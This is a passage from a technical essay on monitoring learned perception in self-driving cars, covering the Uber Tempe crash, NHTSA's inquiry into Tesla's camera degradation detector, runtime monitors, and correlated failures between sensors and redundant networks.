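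The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified the pedestrian. The table is based on its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Outside the car's path |
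| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary, outside the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its movement, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

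The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², it needed about 38 metres to stop, so it had to start responding about 1.9 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the woman. At 2.5 seconds the car could still have stopped in time, but the software predicted that she would stay in the next lane. The software recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds, too late to avoid her by braking alone.

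The system then waited one second before acting. Uber had programmed this pause before emergency manoeuvres because the system raised too many false alarms, and the pause gave it time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. By the same arithmetic as above, hard braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 30 mph. According to police findings reported by WNYC, the operator, who was supposed to step in, had been watching a television programme.

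Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. One of its concerns was that the two sets of radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Streetsblog LA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, which gives slightly different timings and says Uber's emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled while the vehicle is under computer control".

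Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its factory system switched on. According to the NTSB, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Although Volvo was testing its own product, the results suggest that a separate braking system would probably have saved her life. They are weaker evidence about learning, because a system that recognises pedestrians with a camera may well contain a trained model too.

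Perception Simplex might not have helped Herzberg, because its safety layer intervenes only when an obstacle is missing from the main system's list, and she was on that list under changing labels for more than five seconds. A monitor would have had the necessary information if it braked for anything that could reach the car's path, whatever its label or predicted route, or if it treated the unstable label as a warning.

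### Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla's cars have a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. Tesla added it when it began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether it works as intended in cars that use Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system.

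In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. It described the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The 2026 opening document, which has the same title, narrows the suspected defect to silent failure, meaning a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

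By then, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers included more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA said that in each of those, the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

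A late warning is of little use at speed. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) approaches a stopped vehicle, the driver takes two seconds to react, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs

$$30 \times 2 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 60 + 75 = 135 \text{ m},$$

so the alert has to come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A detector that responds only once the cameras have lost the vehicle ahead may be correct and still too late.

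Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash from the previous November to the regulator. Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean it would have prevented them, because an earlier alert affects a crash only if the driver responds. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and updated versions of the detector, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

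These nine crashes show that the detector can fail to give a warning in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often it fails. NHTSA mainly learns of cases that ended in a crash. If the detector warns in time and the driver brakes, there is no crash to report. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting. A failure rate would require the total number of failures and the number of situations that called for a warning, and the nine cases provide neither.

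In July 2026, NHTSA asked for better numbers on two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each version, it requested the size of the training and test data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses. The question about training data suggests that the detector is a trained model. If so, Tesla is using a learned monitor to check learned perception, and the same lack of dusty images could weaken both.

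In the letter, NHTSA also asks about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier. The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras, and wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, but the title suggests that radar may have detected things the cameras missed, which would bear directly on Tesla's case for using cameras alone.

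NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any study of the effect on drivers. A monitor that detects a problem can still fail to protect anyone if its alarm is easy to overlook. Another question is which changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased the number of missed hazards.

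Tesla says it has also improved the cameras' input. In April 2025 it described a "direct photon-counting" method. According to NHTSA, Tesla said this method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. In March 2026 the agency did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the updated detector or which cars had it. Better processing of camera data might make dangerous glare rarer, but it can't restore light that dense fog or dust has blocked.

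NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document. The request for the detector's error counts was not among them, so that answer was due on 12 August. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as ongoing in mid-October 2026, and news reports up to early December mention neither a recall nor a closure.

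### Monitors for learned perception

Tesla's detector is a type of runtime monitor. Runtime monitors run alongside a network and look for signs that its output is unreliable. They use uncertainty estimates, detect unfamiliar inputs, or check outputs for consistency.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their answers. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities from network $m$, $\bar{p}$ their average over $M$ networks, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how undecided a set of probabilities is. Then

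$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D,$$

where $D$ measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose four networks judge whether something occupies a patch of road. If each of them says 50%, the total entropy is 1 bit and $D$ is zero, because all of them find the image equally ambiguous. If two say 99% and two say 1%, the total is again 1 bit, but $D$ is about 0.92. This second pattern is typical of an image unlike the training data, where nothing has forced the networks to agree.

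A monitor could slow the car in both cases. But if all four networks give a probability of 1% when a pedestrian is standing there, the total entropy is only 0.08 bits and $D$ is zero. Networks trained on the same images can easily make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look more reliable. Running several networks also takes several times the computing power, unless they share most of their layers, and sharing layers makes it more likely that they make the same errors.

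Detectors of unfamiliar inputs look at the network's internal features instead of its answer. One method records the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the features on the training images, and then measures how far a new image's features $f$ lie from that average:

$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}.$$

Dividing by the spread makes a deviation in a feature count for more if that feature hardly varied in training. An image full of glare may produce a large $d$ even when the network gives its answer a high softmax probability, so the method can catch a failure that the softmax probabilities don't reveal.

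However, a network can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail in a familiar one. In a new city, the buildings, signs and road surfaces may push $d$ above the threshold while the network still detects every pedestrian, and the car would keep stopping unnecessarily. It is worse for the monitor to miss a real failure. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an ordinary road at night may change only a few pixels, so the image as a whole looks familiar. If the network's features contain no information about her, a monitor that reads the same features cannot detect that the network missed her.

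Consistency checks compare outputs that ought to agree. Solid objects do not vanish or turn from a vehicle into a bicycle, so a monitor can raise an alarm when a tracked object disappears in plain view or its label keeps changing. Such a check could have flagged the changing labels in Tempe seconds before the impact. It might also have caught the further Tesla crashes in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead, but it could not have caught those in which the software never detected the vehicle, because there was no earlier output to compare.

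Checks between sensors can cover that case, because the monitor can slow the car whenever radar and cameras disagree, without identifying which is wrong. But if both sensors rely on networks trained on similar data, they may miss the same object. If the second sensor is a radar or lidar with fixed processing, the check is already a form of the non-learned sensing path, and weather that degrades those sensors also degrades the check.

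### Misses depend on the permitted false alarms

Any monitor with an adjustable threshold can catch every failure by sounding the alarm constantly, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. Researchers studying unfamiliar inputs often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then report how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepts. This setting is convenient for comparing methods, but it raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar images, which is far from what a car needs.

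Suppose a monitor makes one decision every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If it rejects 5% of familiar scenes, it raises 18 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one every 100 hours, it can reject at most one familiar scene in 36,000.

A method that performs well at the looser setting can fail at the stricter one. If a monitor's scores followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar scenes and on 3 for dangerous ones, the threshold at the 95% setting would be 1.64 and the monitor would miss about 9% of dangerous scenes. At one false alarm per 36,000 scenes, the threshold would rise to 4.03 and the monitor would miss about 85%. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, but a result at the 95% setting is weak evidence of performance at the setting a car could use.

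A monitor that only slows the vehicle slightly can tolerate more false alarms than one that brakes hard, so a graded response recovers some of this loss. Tesla's yellow alert without a chime is also a milder response, but a driver may ignore it, and a driverless car has nobody to alert.

### What would settle the question

The most important measure of the monitor is the share of dangerous perception misses for which it fails to raise an alarm early enough for the car to stop. This corresponds to $q$ in the earlier calculation of crash rates, with the added requirement that the alarm come in time. Engineers could measure it by replaying recorded drives in which lidar and human reviewers have located every obstacle. They would select the moments when the network missed an obstacle close to the car's path and check whether the monitor had raised an alarm in time. They would have to fix the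 alarm threshold beforehand, at a tolerable number of false alarms per hour, and report the results separately for glare, fog, dust and cities absent from the training data.

The error counts that NHTSA requested come close to measuring whether learned perception reports its own failures, but they may measure something different. A detector trained to recognise fog can be scored as correct for raising an alarm in fog, whether or not the cameras missed a vehicle, and for staying silent in clear air while the network overlooks a truck. NHTSA also requested the intervals between the onset of poor visibility, its recognition and the alert, which would help show whether the warning comes in time.

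Such a test needs far fewer cases than a test based on deaths. If the monitor raised a timely alarm on each of $n$ independent misses, the result would support a silent share below 1% at 95% confidence once

$$0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

which requires 299 misses. Collecting them is still difficult, because dangerous misses are rare in a good system and many frames of the same overlooked truck count as one case. Developers can create more by deleting obstacles from the network's output, but an artificial deletion leaves the network's features intact, so it does not reproduce the conditions under which a learned monitor is most likely to fail.

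Engineers could also use the same recordings to test the case for non-learned sensing. They could run a learned monitor and a fixed lidar rule on the 299 misses, set both to the same number of needless stops per hour, and count how many misses each catches.

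## Whether different sensors fail together

If a network and a separate lidar rule each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss the same pedestrian. This is valid only if the lidar rule does as well on the pedestrians the network missed as on everyone else. But a pedestrian who is far away, in fog or half hidden by a van is harder for almost any sensor to detect, so the two channels are likely to miss some of the same people.

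### Hard scenes

*A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models programs that several teams write separately from one specification, so that a vote among the programs can mask a bug. The model gives each input a difficulty, the chance that a program from such a team fails on it. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs difficult.

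The same model fits sensors. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that channel A misses an obstacle in scene $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for channel B. If the channels miss independently once the scene is fixed, the average over all scenes is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive when scenes that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. For the formula to hold, the "scene" must include anything that affects both channels, such as dirt on the car or a fault in its power supply.

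Two channels that share no parts or bugs can still fail together far more often than their individual miss rates suggest, if their misses are concentrated in the same scenes. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each channel misses 10% of the obstacles in those scenes and none elsewhere. Each channel then misses 1 in 1,000 overall. If their misses within hard scenes are independent, both channels miss 1 in 100 obstacles there, and 1 in 10,000 over all scenes. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give 1 in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

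In the next case, 1% of scenes are still hard for each channel, but only some of A's hard scenes are also hard for B.

| Share of A's hard scenes that are hard for B | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0% | Never |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1%, so that row matches simple multiplication. With less overlap, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent channels would. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes this possibility and adds that the worst case is Eckhardt and Lee's original one, in which the same inputs are difficult for both channels. Engineers combine sensors that use different physical principles to try to reduce the overlap. Lidar supplies its own light, for example, so a dark road that is hard for a camera need not be hard for lidar.

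Sensors with different weaknesses can still perform poorly at the same time. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) uses an invented perception system in which hidden and small objects impair one sensor, while dense traffic and distance impair the other. Dense traffic also hides objects, so it can impair both sensors at once. An analysis that treats dense traffic and hidden objects as unrelated would underestimate how often this happens.

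### Programs that separate teams wrote

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Twenty-three were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed.

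Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. A later analysis of the bugs found that some programmers had made quite different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, much as the difficulty model predicts.

Students wrote the programs, and the inputs were random rather than from a real radar. Still, separate development by itself clearly did not produce independent failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the research that followed and conclude that diverse programs are more reliable than a single one, but that researchers disagree about how much more. They consider the assumption of independence untenable and the actual degree of dependence hard to assess.

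### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe dependence with a single number, the beta factor $\beta$. It is the share of a channel's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other channel. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\beta$ at 10%, shared causes contribute 1 in 10,000 and coincidence contributes less than 1 in a million. Once $\beta$ is well above $p$, coincidence hardly matters. Making each channel ten times more reliable then makes the pair only ten times more reliable, whereas a pair of independent channels would become a hundred times more reliable. The earlier example with identical hard scenes has a $\beta$ of about 10%, since whenever A misses, the scene is one that B has a one in ten chance of missing too.

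For hardware, designers usually estimate $\beta$ from a checklist of protective measures, which machinery standards turn into a score. This is reasonable for a pair of relays in a cabinet, but perception depends far more on its surroundings. Suppose $\beta$ is 1% in clear weather and 60% in fog, and a tenth of a channel's misses happen in fog. The average $\beta$ is then about 7%, which is far too high for clear weather and far too low for fog, when the second channel is most needed.

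### Weather and dirt

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of bad camera, lidar and radar data into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Researchers have studied weather more than any other cause. Fog is the obvious threat to a lidar-based monitor because it scatters both visible light and laser light.

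For Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues use the rule of thumb that lidar range is inversely proportional to the attenuation coefficient $\sigma$, a measure of how strongly the air weakens the beam. Their coefficients are 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for dense fog, so a lidar with a range of 75 metres in clear air would reach 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in fog. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and half a second of delay, a car could stop within that range from at most 27 km/h in haze and walking pace in fog.

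These figures look much too pessimistic. Coefficients of this size are normally per kilometre, and on that reading clear air removes less than 1% of a beam over 75 metres. What limits the range on a clear day is mainly that the reflected light spreads out, so that its strength falls with the square of the distance. If the returning power is proportional to $e^{-2\sigma R}/R^2$, the range $R$ in bad weather satisfies

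$$R\,e^{\sigma R} = R_0\,e^{\sigma_0 R_0},$$

where $R_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the range and coefficient in clear air. A 75-metre range then shrinks to about 70 metres in haze and 47 metres in fog with a coefficient of 10. In very thick fog, where a person can see only 50 metres, the coefficient is about 78 and the range about 18 metres. The car could still drive at 47 km/h.

This calculation is also optimistic because it counts only lost light. Fog droplets reflect light back to the lidar too, which can produce false returns from close by, as Bansal and colleagues note. The true range in fog therefore probably lies between the two estimates and depends on how well the software rejects those returns. Bansal and colleagues leave an accurate calculation to other work, and a designer would have to measure the particular lidar's range in fog before relying on either estimate.

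Car radar works at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely affects it. Raindrops are larger, and heavy rain weakens a radar signal by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, or 2 decibels over the round trip to a car 100 metres ahead. Since a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, this loss shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth. Fog is therefore a shared cause of failure for cameras and lidar but hardly for radar, which is a good reason to consider radar for the monitor.

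Dirt can make different sensors fail together. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as highly resilient to bad weather, but also cite studies in which water and dust on the radar's surface degraded its performance. Spray from a truck can coat the camera lens, lidar window and radar cover within the same second. The sensors respond differently to conditions in the air, but each sits behind an exterior surface that can get dirty. Separate wipers and different mounting positions help, but using a different wavelength helps only partly.

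### Calibration, power and timing

The software needs the exact direction each sensor points. Vibration and heat can shift the mountings, and Possenti and colleagues cite work on calibration drift caused by temperature in both lidar and radar. Hot weather could therefore misalign both at once, even though they work on different physical principles. The errors may differ, in which case comparing the two sensors may reveal the problem.

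Calibration can also create a dependence between sensors. Suppose a technician adjusts the radar until its detections match the lidar's. If the lidar points one degree too high, the radar will too, and a check for disagreement between them won't detect the error. Calibrating each sensor against a fixed target in the workshop avoids this, although a badly placed target would still misalign both.

Timing errors can also affect one sensor or both. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s and only its lidar data arrive 200 milliseconds late, the lidar data place every stationary obstacle 3 metres further away than the radar data do, and a monitor can detect the mismatch. If both sensors take their timestamps from one faulty clock, both place the obstacle 3 metres too far away, and the car brakes too late.

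A power cut that silences both sensors is easy to recognise, but a voltage dip that weakens their signals and leaves them running is harder to detect. Shared causes in power, timing and hardware are the easiest to remove, because designers can give each channel its own supply, clock and computer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly says that technical measures can often deal with common causes in hardware and software, but that different sensor principles can only reduce common factors in perception performance, not eliminate them.

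### Fusion and a correct sensor that lost the vote

Sensors stop being independent if one piece of software combines their data before it is checked. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that cameras, radar and lidar that feed a single world model are redundant but not independent, and recommends separate sensing subsystems, the arrangement Mobileye adopted. A bug in the fusion software, or a setting that gives too little weight to the lidar, can hide an obstacle that the lidar detected clearly.

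In learned fusion, the trained model sets the weight given to each sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, object that nobody can inspect these weights before deployment to see which sensor the network will rely on in a given place. They built an explicit map of camera and lidar reliability around the car and added it to four fusion detectors, which improved the standard accuracy score by up to 1.3 points. An engineer can examine such a map in advance, but the fusion network still determines how much the map is used.

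Rules for combining sensors can also do harm when they are simple and correct. In the earlier example, each channel misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and both miss 1 in 10,000. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it overlooks 1 in 10,000. If it brakes only when both agree, it overlooks every obstacle that either one misses, which is

$$0.001 + 0.001 - 0.0001 = 0.0019,$$

nearly twice as many as with a single sensor. Designers who require agreement do so to avoid false alarms, and the price is more missed obstacles.

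When three sensors are combined by majority vote, two with the same fault can outvote one that works. This happened to an Airbus A320 that crashed into the sea near Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. French investigators found that water had got into two of them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before the crash. The water froze during the flight and held both vanes at almost the same angle.

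The flight computers compare the three sensors and reject one that disagrees with the other two, so they rejected the working vane. The pilots then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its automatic stall protection. That protection relied on the frozen vanes, and the aircraft stalled. Improvising the check so close to the ground was also a cause of the accident, but the vote among three sensors of one kind had made a shared fault look like a reliable measurement. Water in the vanes' bearings would not have affected a value calculated from airspeed and the aircraft's attitude, though that calculation could have failed for other reasons.

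### Training data and deceptive objects

Two networks can also share a fault through their training. If annotators never label fallen ladders, a camera network and a lidar network both learn to treat them as background, even if different companies designed the networks. Annotators often draw boxes around lidar points and then transfer them to the camera images. An object that returned no laser light may go unlabelled in both, so the camera network learns to ignore objects that lidar can't detect. A fixed lidar rule isn't trained on labels, but its designers may have chosen its thresholds by testing it on the same labels.

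Some objects are physically difficult for more than one type of sensor to detect. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) describes an expert analysis that identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both camera and lidar. A camera pointed at a glass wall records whatever is behind it, and most of a lidar's laser light passes through the glass. Both sensors rely on light, which limits how different they are. An ultrasonic sensor would detect the glass at close range because sound bounces off it.

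*Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) showed that an attacker can use a computer to adjust the shape of an ordinary-looking object, such as a traffic cone, until the camera and lidar networks in driving software both fail to detect it. More than 90% of attempts succeeded. The object still reflected laser light, but its shape exploited how the networks interpreted the readings, so a fixed rule working on raw lidar data would probably have detected it. Against this attack, a second channel without trained models would help more than another sensor that relies on a network.

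### How redundant neural networks fail

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often networks make the same errors. They began by estimating that it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images, in the most favourable case, to show directly that a perception system is much safer than a human driver.

Testing would require far fewer images if the channels failed independently. Two such channels could each fail once in 10,000 images and still fail together only once in 100 million, so engineers would only need enough data to test each channel against the easier target. In the researchers' best case, two independent channels reduce the requirement from 1.5 trillion images to 52 million, and three reduce it to about 1.5 million.

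They then worked out what happens when failures are correlated. For two channels that each fail with a small probability $p$ and whose failures have correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \rho p + p^2.$$

The correlation $\rho$ plays the same role as the beta factor. It is 0 for independent channels and 1 for two that always fail together. Even at $\rho = 0.01$, which Gottschalk and colleagues consider rare in nature, the number of test images needed falls only about a hundredfold. After they allow for separate test sets, testing two such channels still takes 37 billion images.

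The experiments used small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. When two networks were trained on the same letters, the correlation between their errors was 0.71. Changing the network's design or its random starting weights made almost no difference. Training each network on a separate half of the letters lowered the correlation to 0.58, and for the photographs it fell from about 0.73 to 0.65. If two networks are each wrong on about 10% of letters and their errors have a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on about 6.5% of letters. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1%.

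The researchers also sorted the images by how confident the networks were. Among the images on which the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so if one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Among the images on which they were least confident, it fell to between about 0.25 and 0.45. A monitor that treats agreement between confident networks as reassurance could therefore miss errors they share. Some of these confident errors may be wrong labels, which make correct answers look wrong, but the results don't rule out real errors.

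Training the networks to disagree had mixed results. A strong penalty for shared errors reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty brought the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Different inputs had a larger effect. In another experiment, five networks classified three-dimensional digits, each from its own viewing angle. The average correlation was about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for five networks that saw identical letters, though the comparison isn't exact because the tasks differ. For 97% of the digits, at least one of the five networks was right. But five views of one digit are less varied than a camera and a radar, and each network was wrong on 18% to 30% of the digits, far too often for use on a road. Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not apply directly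 to cameras, lidar and radar. They claim only that nobody should take independence for granted, even with different sources of data.

### Camera and lidar on the same objects

Cao and colleagues made a much more realistic measurement. They ran a camera network and a lidar network separately on recorded city driving from the nuScenes dataset and checked which networks found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The table shows each sensor's miss rate, calculated by adding up their results. The last column shows the product of the two rates, which is how often both sensors would have missed an object if their misses were independent.

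| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Overall, the correlation between camera and lidar misses is about 0.40. The camera network missed 37% of the objects that the lidar network found and 78% of those that the lidar network missed. Distance explains part of this, since faraway objects are small in the image and receive few laser pulses, but within every distance band the two sensors still miss more objects together than they would if their misses were independent.

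The two sensors do complement each other for some objects. In total, 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks, probably because a cone is a small target for lidar but its colour stands out in an image. A lidar-based monitor is therefore least able to catch the camera's mistakes on small objects, where the camera is most valuable.

The miss rates are much higher than a car's rate of dangerous errors. The dataset includes objects that are far away, mostly hidden or nowhere near the car's path. A detection also counted only if its box overlapped the labelled one enough when seen from above, so a camera that detected a car but misjudged its distance by a few metres was scored as missing it, even though a monitor might well have braked for that box. The researchers scored each frame separately, so a parked car that both sensors missed for ten frames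 counts as ten joint misses.

Cao and colleagues used a neural network for each sensor, and both networks were trained on the same dataset. The correlation of 0.40 therefore reflects difficulties in the scene as well as any blind spots from shared training. A fixed lidar rule would still be affected by difficult scenes, but not by shared training. The study also did not include radar, whose faults are the least studied of the three sensors. Possenti and colleagues find comparatively little research on radar faults and few experiments on faults that affect several sensors at once.

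### When a better controller weakens the monitor

Training the main controller can change how much its failures overlap with the safety monitor's, even if the monitor has separate sensors and no learned parts. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows this in the CARLA simulator. A neural network learned to drive by trial and error. A monitor with fixed rules used a lidar that the network didn't have, tracked obstacles between scans, and braked if the car came too close to one.

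The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version on 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trip with the monitor on, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, to see which crashes it would have prevented. The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented.

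| Crashes per km | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, network alone | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal traffic, with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, network alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles, with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In normal traffic, the monitor's coverage fell from 76% with the second version of the driver to 57% with the fifth, although the monitor was unchanged. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more when both did. Estimating the fifth version's crash rate from the coverage measured with the second would have given a figure 39% too low.

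In a made-up example, the network causes 100 hazards over some distance. The monitor fails on 5% of the 80 easy ones and 90% of the 20 hard ones, so there are 4 + 18 = 22 crashes. Further training removes 70 of the easy hazards, which leaves 0.5 + 18 = 18.5 crashes. Coverage, the share of hazards the monitor handles, has dropped from 78% to 38%, but the car is safer. If training also teaches the network a bold manoeuvre that adds five hard hazards, crashes rise to 23, even though there are now only 35 hazards. Total crashes therefore rise only if the new version adds hazards that the monitor can't handle, so lower coverage is not a problem in itself.

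The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real one. The researchers trained only one network, so the results can't show how often such reversals occur, and they offer the numbers only as proof that the effect exists. The setup also favoured the monitor, because needless braking could never cause a crash. Despite the loss of coverage, every version of the car was safer with the monitor than without it.

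Developers therefore have to retest the monitor together with the main system after each update to the learned software. This weakens one attraction of a simple monitor, that engineers could measure its reliability once and keep relying on the figure. A proof about which obstacles a lidar rule detects still holds after an update, because it doesn't depend on the controller, but the share of real hazards that the proof covers can change. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the controller would make the effect stronger. It might, because the controller would learn to avoid exactly the hazards the monitor already catches.

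### What joint-failure data would be needed

The evidence suggests that sensors that use different physical principles fail together considerably less often, but are still not independent. Lidar works in the dark, where cameras perform poorly, and radar works in fog, which impairs both cameras and lidar. Different sensors can still fail together when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, a clock they share is wrong, or both training sets lack a label. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. For example, backing up a lidar with a radar instead of a second lidar protects against fog as well as a broken lidar.

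The most useful number would be the share of the main system's dangerous misses that the monitor's sensor misses too. The earlier calculation, which gave 299 misses for a limit of 1%, applies here too: showing that the share is below $b$ takes about $3/b$ independent misses, all of which the second sensor must catch. If the main system misses an obstacle in a fraction $p$ of scenes, collecting that many misses takes about

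$$\frac{3}{b\,p}$$

scenes. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $b$ at 1%, that is 3 million scenes, enough to show that both channels miss fewer than 1 in a million. Showing that they are as good as independent requires $b$ to be as small as $p$, which takes 300 million scenes. That is as many as a direct test of the pair would need. Gottschalk and colleagues reached the same result from the correlation formula: proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system without any assumption about redundancy. Developers can therefore hope to demonstrate a hundredfold benefit from a second channel, but a ten-thousandfold one would have to rest largely on physical arguments.

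The scenes also have to include difficult conditions, because developers can learn little about fog from data recorded in clear weather. They would need separate counts of joint misses for each kind of weather, for dirty and misaligned sensors, and for small or transparent objects, along with an estimate of how often each condition occurs. Some of these conditions are too rare or too dangerous to record on the road. Possenti and colleagues have published software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. Developers could use it to apply the same spray of dirt or the same timing error to the data from all three sensors and count the joint misses. They would still need records from real vehicles to find out how often each fault occurs.

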